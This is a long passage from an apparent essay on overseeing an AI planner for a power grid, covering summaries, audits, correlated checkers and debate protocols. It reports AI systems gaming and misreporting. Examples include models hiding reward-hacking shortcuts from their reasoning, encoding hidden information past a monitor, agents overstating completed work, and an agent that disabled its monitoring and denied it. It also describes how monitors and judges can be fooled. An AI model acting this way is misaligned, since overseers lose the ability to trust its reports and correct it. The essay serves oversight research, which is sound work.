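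Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accident of this kind in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google meant to penalise shortcuts, tricks that earn a good score without doing the task properly. It mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could lose reward for discussing a shortcut.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, there would have been 126 at the end. The model would have taken about 46 of these without mentioning them, up from 11, and mentioned about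 80, down from 89. Anyone who relied on the reasoning would therefore have seen slightly fewer shortcuts, even though the total had risen.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though the evidence is a single small run and one comparison.

Similar accidents have happened elsewhere. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents give people a misleading picture of current models, and that later models could inherit the problem if developers train them on the earlier models' reasoning. However, *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* reports that earlier findings are inconsistent on whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning less informative.

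Penalising only a model's final answer may also change what it writes in its reasoning. In toy experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that when training penalised a model for mentioning in its answer that it had cheated, the model stopped mentioning it in its reasoning too. If an authority marked down summaries for alarming sentences, the planner might therefore also stop writing such sentences in its reasoning, where the authority would have looked next.

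### Leaving the summary out of training

The simplest remedy is for developers never to reward a planner for how reviewers react to its summaries. Training then gives the planner no reason to prefer plans that read well, but the planner also loses feedback that teaches it to write clearly and mention what people care about. Developers could replace some of that feedback by rewarding summaries of old plans for matching what auditors later found, although the supply of old plans is limited.

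This doesn't remove the pressure from the authority's own choices. An authority that rejects nine plans and approves the tenth has selected from ten drafts, regardless of who trained the planner.

Shapira and colleagues suggest changing the reward instead. The smallest correction that stops sycophancy from growing, they find, amounts to a penalty for agreeing with the user. This is practical for sycophancy because a checker can detect whether an answer agrees with the user, but the authority has no such checker for a harm that nobody has noticed.

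### Judging each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train AI systems that take many steps. Suppose a planner takes the temperature sensors off a power line for maintenance in March, then runs the line too hot in May. The savings from May look excellent because no sensor recorded the heat. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the planner to maximise total reward across all its steps, so it can learn that removing the sensors in March leads to higher reward in May.

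With their method, the reward for a step is

immediate result + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

Rewards from later steps don't count toward the reward for the current one, so removing the sensors earns only what the engineers expect it to be worth, which is very little. The planner can still learn to take actions whose benefits come years later, but only if the engineers can see in advance why those actions would help.

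The researchers tested this in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that almost any program would pass. The new method scored lower on the reward measured during training, but its programs did much better on tests the model hadn't written. In the second, a model that reviewed loan applications learned under ordinary training to encode the applicant's nationality so that it got past a monitor looking for it. In the third, a simple simulated robot learned to block a camera so that it could score twice. The new method prevented all three tricks without giving the overseer any extra information.

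The overseer has to make the estimate before seeing what happens. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step tricks could return. Estimating in advance means giving up the most informative kind of feedback, along with good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues mention an AlphaGo move that baffled professionals in 2016. An expert who had to approve each move in advance would probably have marked it down. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 because they thought those systems could do too little harm to justify the loss.

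Step-by-step approval also can't catch a flaw contained in a single step. If each of 10,000 grid changes costs everyone a cent in wear, each would still win approval on its own. The planner would still gain by making a step look more useful than it is. The method is most useful against harms that need several steps to work together, such as removing a sensor and then exploiting its absence.

### Searching less

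The authority could limit the number of drafts. If one draft in a hundred is harmful, the chance that ten drafts include a harmful one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. So the chosen plan is harmful at most 10% of the time, however attractive the harmful plans look. But in the model, the chosen plan's apparent merit averages 1.6 with ten drafts, compared with 3.7 with a thousand, which is a real loss if the harm turns out to be small.

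A limit is hard to enforce on a planner that compares thousands of options in its reasoning before it writes anything down. It might be easier to change how the planner chooses. Suppose it scores a million drafts and submits one at random from the top tenth. Any flaw would then be at most ten times as common among submitted plans as among all the drafts. In the model, submitted plans would have an average merit on the page of about 1.8, and 7.5% of them would be harmful. An official might find it awkward to explain to voters why the authority didn't take the plan that looked best.

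### Auditing a sample

The authority could also pick some plans for a deep audit, in which a team of engineers spends months simulating one plan and looking for problems. A region that redesigns its grid once in a generation has few approved plans to sample, but it can sample the planner's drafts. It should take, say, the thirty highest-ranked drafts and thirty chosen at random.

Suppose an audit finds half of the hidden harms. If 54% of the top drafts are harmful and 1% of the others are, the engineers should find about eight harmful plans in the first group and probably none in the second. That would show that the ranking favours harmful plans. If they found one or two in each group, selection would probably not be raising the share of harmful plans by much.

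Sixty deep audits would be very expensive, and even thirty clean audits of the top drafts wouldn't rule out harm among them. If 19% of the top drafts were harmful, the engineers would have about a 5% chance of finding none. They would also miss any harm that simulation can't reveal, as with the refrigerants of 1930.

The authority can respond to what the audits find by adding headings to the page, or by no longer using the planner for this kind of work. It could also have the developers train the planner to pass audits, but that would push the planner toward harms that audits miss. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports anecdotally that as the company increased this kind of training, its agents found more complex tricks that were harder to detect. Training on audits might still be worth doing, because harms that survive months of checking should be rarer than harms that don't fit on a page, provided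 the authority keeps some audits out of the training to see whether they find anything new.

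## Who should write the summary?

The planner is the obvious choice to write the page about the grid. It worked out the 10,000 changes, and it may be the only one that has information about a load rhythm that cracks insulation. But an alarming page makes approval less likely, and training may have taught the planner to seek approval. The writer of an independent summary, a person or system other than the planner, has less reason to make the plan look good but might not understand it.

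Accountants and regulators have dealt with a version of this problem for a long time.

### Who pays the auditor

A company's managers write its annual accounts because they know the business, and an outside auditor checks the accounts. The company pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to challenge the managers. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after admitting that it had overstated its profits. American law has since barred auditors from selling most consulting to the companies they audit, but the companies still pay for the audits.

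We can't infer from one scandal whether the fees caused the bad audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

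The researchers and the state regulator changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent technical staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by a modest amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

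The experiment made these changes together, so we can't tell how much random assignment and pooled pay would have done without the repeat measurements. I suspect the repeat measurements mattered a lot, since an auditor who never gets caught can save effort by inventing numbers, no matter who pays.

 

The grid authority would come closest to repeating the old Gujarat system if it let the company that sells the planner also pick the AI system that reviews the plans. It could easily avoid that by choosing the reviewer itself. The harder problem is that the Gujarat auditors could always find the truth by measuring a chimney's emissions, but the effects of a grid plan haven't happened yet. An independent writer has to predict them, and better incentives don't improve anyone's ability to do that.

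### Agents' accounts of their own work

An authority that lets the planner summarize its own plan should know how far to trust the summary. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, which usually finish a job by reporting what they did. Writing such a report should be easier than summarizing a plan, because the agent only has to describe its own past actions, and a record of them exists.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also classified 339 such claims that agents had admitted after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated how well the work had succeeded. In one case, a user complained that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create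 the tables and reported that they would now exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors, because the code skipped any instruction that began with a comment, and every instruction did.

Most of these agents had done real work. One merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct, and would probably have accepted that report.

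Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and recorded which files each agent opened. The files together were small enough for every model to take in at once. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file, but in 68% of runs the agent still left at least one file uncovered.

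In 53% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, which is a distortion. In another 27%, it didn't mention the gap, which is an omission. The agent admitted the gap in only about a fifth of them. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so 68% is not a typical failure rate. More capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to hide a gap, which is more worrying for the authority. Making agents delegate parts of the job to subagents got more files read, but the reviews that stayed incomplete were still misleading at least 83% of the time.

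Laboratories publish much lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that in 0.18% of training episodes the model's final account contradicted what it had done, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The gap between 0.18% and 37% is mostly due to different definitions. Anthropic's detector flags only clear-cut contradictions, while Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence. The rates do seem to be falling. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, says that on another of Anthropic's tests the share of dishonest code summaries fell from 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.6% for Claude Fable 5.

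Anthropic's results on omissions are less reassuring. In one test, the project's files already contained the solution to a coding task, for example in an old version. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Researchers also examined the internal activity of an early version of the model and found cases in which it seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out of its answer. Anthropic didn't think these cases indicated serious misalignment, and that may be right, but the omission would still mislead a reviewer who needed the caveat.

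Agents also sometimes lie about things that directly affect oversight. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

Inaccurate reports mostly overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the record didn't support, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was wrong. These numbers are small, and OpenAI's work on confessions did find some false admissions. Still, an authority could accept most of the problems a planner reports and spend its time checking the planner's claims of success.

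A separate checker can do much of this work if it has the records. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report along with the agent's full history. The model caught 60% of the unfaithful claims when asked to find them. A checker built on the same model to look for the kinds of false claim the researchers had catalogued caught 87%, and 91% of its alarms were correct. So whoever checks the planner should get its working files and a list of the ways earlier summaries went wrong. But these checkers were comparing a report with things that had already happened. The planner's files could show that it never simulated a cold winter, but not whether its forecast for one is right.

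### When two checkers share a blind spot

Suppose the authority has two AI systems look for flaws in the plan, and each misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1%. If they always miss the same flaws, they both miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

0.01 + 0.09 × r

where *r* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for identical ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 5.5%.

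Two checkers can have strongly correlated errors without copying each other. Suppose that, out of every 100 flaws, 9 depend on a fact about transformers that neither checker has learned, and each checker misses a different one of the other 91 by chance. Each misses 10 flaws, but 9 of those are the same, so adding the second checker cuts the number of missed flaws only from 10 to 9.

Language models learn from much of the same text, so we should expect them to share mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right on only 75% of questions but made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would be right about 98% of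 the time.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. That pair is extreme, and the two models may be related, though nobody has publicly described a direct link. But the paper also found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. If this trend continues, a rival model as capable as the planner may be the checker most likely to make the same mistakes.

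*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions and found six that all four models got wrong. The paper warns that agreement between different companies' models is not itself evidence that an answer is correct. This goes a little too far, since agreement between two systems that are usually right should raise our confidence somewhat. The sample was small, and not all of the overlap was statistically significant. But the models made the shared mistakes with high confidence, so an authority couldn't have spotted them by asking how sure the models were.

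These are exam questions, and nobody has measured whether models overlook the same consequences of a large plan. The authority could test its own checkers by giving them old grid plans with known flaws, with any mention of the flaws removed, and recording which flaws each checker misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scores a pair of models by taking the cases where at least one is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. Two checkers that each miss 10% of the flaws would score about 5% if their errors were independent and 100% if they always coincided.

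Checkers might also be more lenient toward work by the same model. Anthropic tested this by showing models examples of unacceptable behaviour and attributing them either to Claude or to another company's model. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient when told that the author was Claude, but only by 0.1 points out of 10, which is too small to matter much. The test changed only the stated author, so it doesn't show whether a model is more lenient toward arguments that resemble its own. A checker may also not check at all. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its subagents' claims without verifying them.

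The Colombian test also points to a better way of using several checkers. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but many of those answers were outvoted. You can't tell which model to believe on an exam, but you can often verify a flaw reported in a plan. If one checker out of 15 reports that a district would depend on a single line in January, an engineer can look at the map and see whether it's true. The authority should therefore collect every flaw that any checker reports and have engineers verify each one. If each of 15 checkers raised 10 concerns and half were spurious, the engineers could have as many as 75 false alarms to dismiss.

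### Four arrangements

The authority could accept the planner's summary as is, have a weaker independent model write one, have a rival model as capable as the planner write one, or keep the planner's summary and attach an independent list of what it leaves out. The table compares how each option would handle the four ways a summary can fail.

| Who writes | Plan has no short, faithful description | Readers lack a concept | Page omits or distorts something | Planner picked the plan for its summary |
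|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | No help, unless it admits this | Can teach the concept, using examples it chose | Depends entirely on its honesty | No help |
| Weaker independent model | No help | Can reveal which passages readers won't follow | Corrects what it can check, misses what it can't work out | Some help |
| Rival of equal ability | Could recognise the problem and report it | Can explain the concept in another way | Catches most errors, except shared ones | More help |
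| Planner's page and an independent list of omissions | Lists that keep turning up new items are a warning | Little help | Corrects omissions that the list's writer can find | Depends on who writes the list |

A weaker model's summary would probably be worse than the planner's in most respects. The weaker model can add up costs and read the maintenance schedule, but it can't predict the effects of an unfamiliar load rhythm. It would be more useful as a test reader, because if it can't follow the planner's explanation of the rhythm, the council probably won't either.

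A rival of equal ability could find most of what a dishonest planner left out, but it would need access to the planner's data and perhaps as much computing power as the planner used, which could roughly double the cost. The rival may also exaggerate harms and get good plans rejected if a competing company owns it or its developers rewarded it for finding faults. To discourage this, the authority could follow Gujarat's example by paying a fixed fee, assigning the work at random, and auditing some of the rival's reports as well as the planner's.

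Using an outside writer doesn't fully solve the problem of selection. An independent writer who asks what the plan cuts from maintenance would probably notice the less frequent transformer inspections and the risk they bring. But if the planner learns what these writers tend to notice, it can search for plans whose harms they miss. Random assignment should make this harder, because a planner that doesn't know which of ten writers will examine its plan can rely only on blind spots that most of them share.

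Of the four options, the best seems to be a page written by the planner with an independent list of what it omits, which is close to how company accounts work. The planner contributes its knowledge, and someone with different incentives looks for what is missing. Writing the list is also easier than writing the page, because a person can notice that the page never mentions noise without understanding the whole plan.

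The writer should list the consequences they expect before seeing the planner's page, since anyone who reads the page first will tend to think about what it mentions. AI judges of medical notes also caught more omissions when they listed the facts first. If the writer expects 60 consequences and finds 45 of them on the page, the council needs to read about only the other 15, and the planner can reply to each.

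### Estimating what both lists miss

If two writers list omissions separately, the authority can estimate how many omissions both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

Say one writer finds 20 omissions, the other finds 16, and 8 are on both lists. The second writer found 8 of the first writer's 20, or 40%. If that writer finds 40% of omissions in general, then 16 is 40% of the total, so there are about 40 altogether:

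20 × 16 / 8 = 40

The two lists together contain 28 different omissions, so about 12 have not been found. If several of the 28 could have changed the verdict, the authority should probably assume that some of the other 12 could too, and commission more lists before it votes.

If the two writers share blind spots, the estimate will be too low. They might have 12 items in common instead of 8, for example. The formula would then give a total of about 27, of which they have found 24, and the search would wrongly look nearly finished. The authority would do better to pair writers who are as different as possible, such as an AI system and a retired grid engineer, even if one of them finds fewer omissions.

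The method also counts only omissions that both writers had some chance of finding. If only the planner has worked out that the load rhythm cracks insulation, that fact is on neither list and isn't among the 12.

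## Is questioning the planner better than reading a summary?

The planner's page and an independent list of its omissions are both finished before the council reads them, so a council member who still wonders what happens to one valley on a freezing night won't find out from either. In an interrogation, the reviewer, or an AI system acting for the reviewer, questions the planner and follows up on its answers. The planner then has to explain only the part of the plan that someone doubts.

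### One line out of 590 trillion

Suppose a chess program reports a forced win in ten moves, and its opponent has about thirty possible replies per turn. A written proof has to cover every reply at every turn, which makes 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, lines of play. At one line a second, reading it would take about 19 million years. A doubter can instead play the opponent's side, choosing one reply at a time, and see after ten replies whether the program has won.

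*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) makes this point with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong program's move is good, but can have a second copy of the program reply to it, let the two copies play to the end, and count the score. If the novice instead picked replies at random, and only one of the 590 trillion lines refuted the claim, they would almost certainly never see it.

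An opponent can narrow a dispute about a total in a similar way. Suppose the planner claims that its 10,000 changes cause $20 million of wear on people's appliances, and the true figure is $100 million. The opponent asks for separate subtotals for the first 5,000 changes and the last 5,000. These have to add up to $20 million, so at least one is too low. The opponent names one that is too low, and the planner has to split that group in half too. After 14 splits, they are arguing about a single change, which engineers can test. This works only for effects that add up, and only if the opponent can tell which half is wrong.

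The last step may also be hard to judge. In this example, the planner and its opponent could end up disagreeing about whether one change costs each person a cent or a fifth of a cent. If the engineers can't measure wear that finely, they can't settle an $80 million dispute.

### From written proofs to arguments

Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, has exact versions of these ideas. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a written proof that a limited checker can verify in a reasonable time. For example, fitting a school's classes into its rooms may be hard, but anyone can check a finished timetable for clashes. The class PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with limited memory and unlimited time, such as working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. Experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than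 NP, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues show how debate gets from NP to PSPACE. Let H be the checker and *q* the question. With a written proof *x*, the checker can confirm claims of the form

there is an *x* for which H(*q*, *x*) is true

With one objection *y* from an opponent, it can confirm claims of the form

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true

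For the grid, *x* could be the plan and *y* a winter. A page can't describe every possible winter, but an opponent can look for the worst one, so the checker has to consider only that winter. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a checker can do as well with one prover it doesn't trust, by asking random questions. His method turns a claim into statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree ten can agree at no more than ten points. If the checker picks one of a million points at random and asks for the value there, a false polynomial has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing.

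These theorems assume a precise question and a checker that is always right about the last step. "Who wins from this position?" is precise, but "Is this plan good for the region?" isn't, and council members make mistakes. The debate theorem also assumes that both sides argue as well as possible. Irving and colleagues say their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and that people would have to test this in each setting. They describe the complexity theory results only as analogies.

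*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves an encouraging theoretical result. The number of points the judge must inspect in a debate need grow only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so doubling the size adds only a fixed amount of reading.

### Questioning one planner

Shamir's method would be ideal for an authority that has a planner and no opponent, but it needs the whole problem in mathematical form, and nobody has a formula for how much a substation's hum would bother a village. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that researchers turned to debate partly because the debate theorem still holds when some steps depend on human judgment. But debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful, and Chen, Kalai and Xi doubt that this is realistic.

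They show that questioning one system can still work when a small share of wrong judgments would not change the verdict. Suppose a verdict depends on 10,000 judgments about what residents would accept, and would stay the same if any 1% of them were wrong. The authority can check the planner's answers by asking residents about a random sample. If more than 1% of the answers are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including a false one. The authority would also need to check mathematically that the verdict follows from the answers, and their protocols provide this check.

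Spot checks are much weaker when the verdict depends on every item being right. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), an organiser checks an AI system's conference schedule for clashes by picking requirements at random and comparing each with the records. One confirmed clash is enough to reject the schedule, but each passed check is only weak evidence for it. If the grid plan broke exactly one of its 10,000 requirements, the authority would need nearly 30,000 random draws for a 95% chance of finding it, about three times as many checks as going through the whole list once.

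Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the checker. In their protocol, one failed check ends the review. If an engineer wrongly fails one good item in a hundred, a flawless plan has about a 5% chance of passing 300 checks. The authority should recheck any failure before it rejects the plan. Engineers can also follow their hunches, but the protocol's guarantee comes from the random checks, so using half the questions for hunches roughly doubles the total number needed.

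Research on more sophisticated ways of questioning a single system is still at an early stage. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a method that restores the AI system to a saved state before every question, so that it can't remember the earlier ones. On the largest test problems, checking took less work than doing the calculation directly, but the system answering the questions did about 60 times as much work as the direct calculation. The problems were also so simple that the checker could have estimated the answers by sampling, without the AI system.

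### A flaw that neither side can find

An honest and capable debater can lose to someone defending a false claim. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which they encountered while running debates between people. A dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater can't locate it.

For example, a quick test will show that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A simple version of the test works on 15. If 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by it would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 4, so 15 isn't prime, and you can work this out without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

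Now suppose a dishonest debater claims that the enormous number is prime. They divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claim that none contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to find out which, they would have to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Whichever range the honest debater picks, the dishonest one can split it into ten more. The judge sees the honest debater insist that there is a mistake but fail to point to it.

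A planner could do this to the grid authority, perhaps unintentionally. It might conclude that no failure will ever spread across the region, and support this with thousands of claims about small groups of lines. A rival system's simulations might produce enough blackouts to show that the conclusion is probably false, but the system might still be unable to find the faulty claim.

The authority could demand a complete argument in steps small enough for people to check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to write out, even when the version an AI system can check is short.

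### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose rules under which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into parts.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the parts are to be true.
3. Alice picks a part, and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low.
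4. She breaks that part into smaller parts, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim so small that a person can judge it.

Alice earns more the further out Bob's estimates are, but only if she is right about the direction of his errors.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob says that the whole claim is false, that exactly one part is false, and that each part has a 90% chance of being true. Alice now has to show that he is wrong about some part. Whichever part she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw by splitting each part into ten smaller ones, the error shrinks to about one point, so she gains almost nothing by making the argument harder to follow.

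Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep Alice's reward for false claims low without using much more computing power than she does, as long as she splits each claim into only a few parts. Their bound on his work includes a factor of eight for every part, or about a billion for ten parts. The proof also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every question her argument raises.

Bob can use the same tactic against true claims by giving slightly low odds on many parts, so the method accepts only arguments whose conclusions stay likely when every part is slightly doubtful. Suppose each part of an argument has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the argument stable if its conclusion then has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. In their example, two-thirds of studies found a drug effective, and the claim that most studies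 support the drug has a ρ of 4.

The claim "all 10,000 changes are safe" has a ρ of 10,000. If exactly one change is dangerous and it is equally likely to be any of them, each has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, yet the claim is certainly false. The method would reject this argument even if every change were safe. The planner would have to find an argument with some margin for error, perhaps by showing that every district could lose two lines at once and still have power. That might require changing the plan too, which engineers would probably welcome.

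An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error. The theorem describes what happens when developers train Alice and Bob until neither can do better, so an authority can't use it to predict how well a particular pair of systems will behave.

### When people ask the questions

Researchers have mostly tested questioning on quizzes with known answers. They compare debate with "consultancy", in which a judge questions one AI system that argues for an answer. The system argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

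*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested people and AI models on science-fiction stories they couldn't read. The debaters and advisers could quote from the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was real. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judge claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 507 people in several experiments on little-known facts in science and technology. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted existing supersonic flights or only funded research into them. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer. The "before" figures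 for Khan and colleagues come from judges who had no help.

| Judges | One adviser, before | One adviser, after | Debate, before | Debate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 60% | 88% |
| AI models, Khan and colleagues | 48% | 54% | 48% | 76% |
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

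Debate helped in every row. Questioning one adviser helped only when the judges hadn't read the story and could get confirmed quotations from it. Carro's debate judges started lower than the judges with one adviser, so they had more room to improve. They still finished only a little above the 50% expected from guessing.

Rahman and colleagues' detailed figures may explain why one adviser helped so little. Judges agreed with the adviser 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If a planner gave true answers nine times out of ten, reviewers who behaved like these judges would be right about 79% of the time. Reviewers who always believed the planner would be right 90% of the time, but they would accept every falsehood.

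Questioning also made people more confident. In Carro and colleagues' study, average confidence among people who questioned one adviser rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy fell slightly. Among people who read a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy improved. A council member who feels reassured after a long session with the planner should therefore not count that feeling as evidence for the plan.

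Talking to each other had a similar effect on Carro's participants. After reading debates, some discussed them in small groups, and their confidence rose from 66 to 71 while their accuracy stayed at about 62%. When the researchers instead combined separate votes from groups of three, giving more weight to confident voters, the result was right 65% of the time. The authority might do better if its members voted before they discussed the plan.

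Judges seem to have benefited more from having a second adviser argue the other side than from being able to ask questions. Carro's debate judges only read what two copies of Claude wrote, while the judges who questioned a single adviser gained nothing. Khan and colleagues found that judges who could interrupt a debate with questions were no more accurate than judges who read a finished one. Judges with a single adviser most often reached a wrong verdict because they failed to make a dishonest adviser quote the relevant passage, and it is hard to know which passage to ask for without having read the story.

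These experiments are a harsh test of advisers, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, which a planner that follows instructions wouldn't do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant, with no opponent arguing against it, did much better than the assistant alone or people working without it. So questioning can work well when the system makes mistakes but is trying to help.

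But a reviewer may not be able to tell when the adviser is wrong. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the adviser chose which answer to defend, and the judges, which were weaker AI models, found it equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse as advisers became more persuasive, but better as debaters became more persuasive. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found the same pattern when it compared skilled human debaters with AI ones. A superhuman planner would presumably be more persuasive than any of these advisers, which is a good reason not to question it without an opponent to argue against it.

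### AI systems as judges

People don't have time to judge thousands of disputes, so an authority might want a weaker but trusted AI system to judge most of them. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although chance could explain that drop, and a small open model's fell from 72% to 48%. Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on nine kinds of task and found that debate beat questioning one adviser on all of them. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

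*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that one independent critique provides most of the benefit. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers instead worked through their disagreements step by step. Compared with ordinary debate, this improved the weakest AI judge's results by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges' results slightly worse.

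A critic can also help during training, when a planner might otherwise learn to write whatever wins approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when there was no critic. Adding a critic rewarded for finding errors kept the judge accurate for much longer, and the model solved more problems. The researchers could check this because the problems had known answers. They warn that, without limits on the model and the critic, the critic may learn to fool the judge instead.

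### Questioning the planner about the grid

The authority could start from the planner's page and ask the planner to defend each sentence. Its engineers already know many good questions to ask, such as which pairs of line failures would cut off a district in January, and they could check that answer against a map. They could also ask how much the plan takes out of maintenance, who pays for it, and what the planner would tell someone who wanted to reject the plan.

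Reviewers can ask the planner broad questions about every kind of harm they care about, such as whether anything in the plan will shorten the life of the transformers. They can't ask about the load rhythm that cracks insulation, because none of them has heard of it, so if the planner falsely answers no to the broad question, they have nothing to follow up.

An AI opponent could suggest follow-up questions for the engineers to ask, such as what the load is at forty particular substations and why the planner chose those hours. Like a rival that writes the summary, it would need the planner's data and might share its blind spots. If it is rewarded for winning, it may also raise false alarms, so every dispute should end in something the engineers can check.

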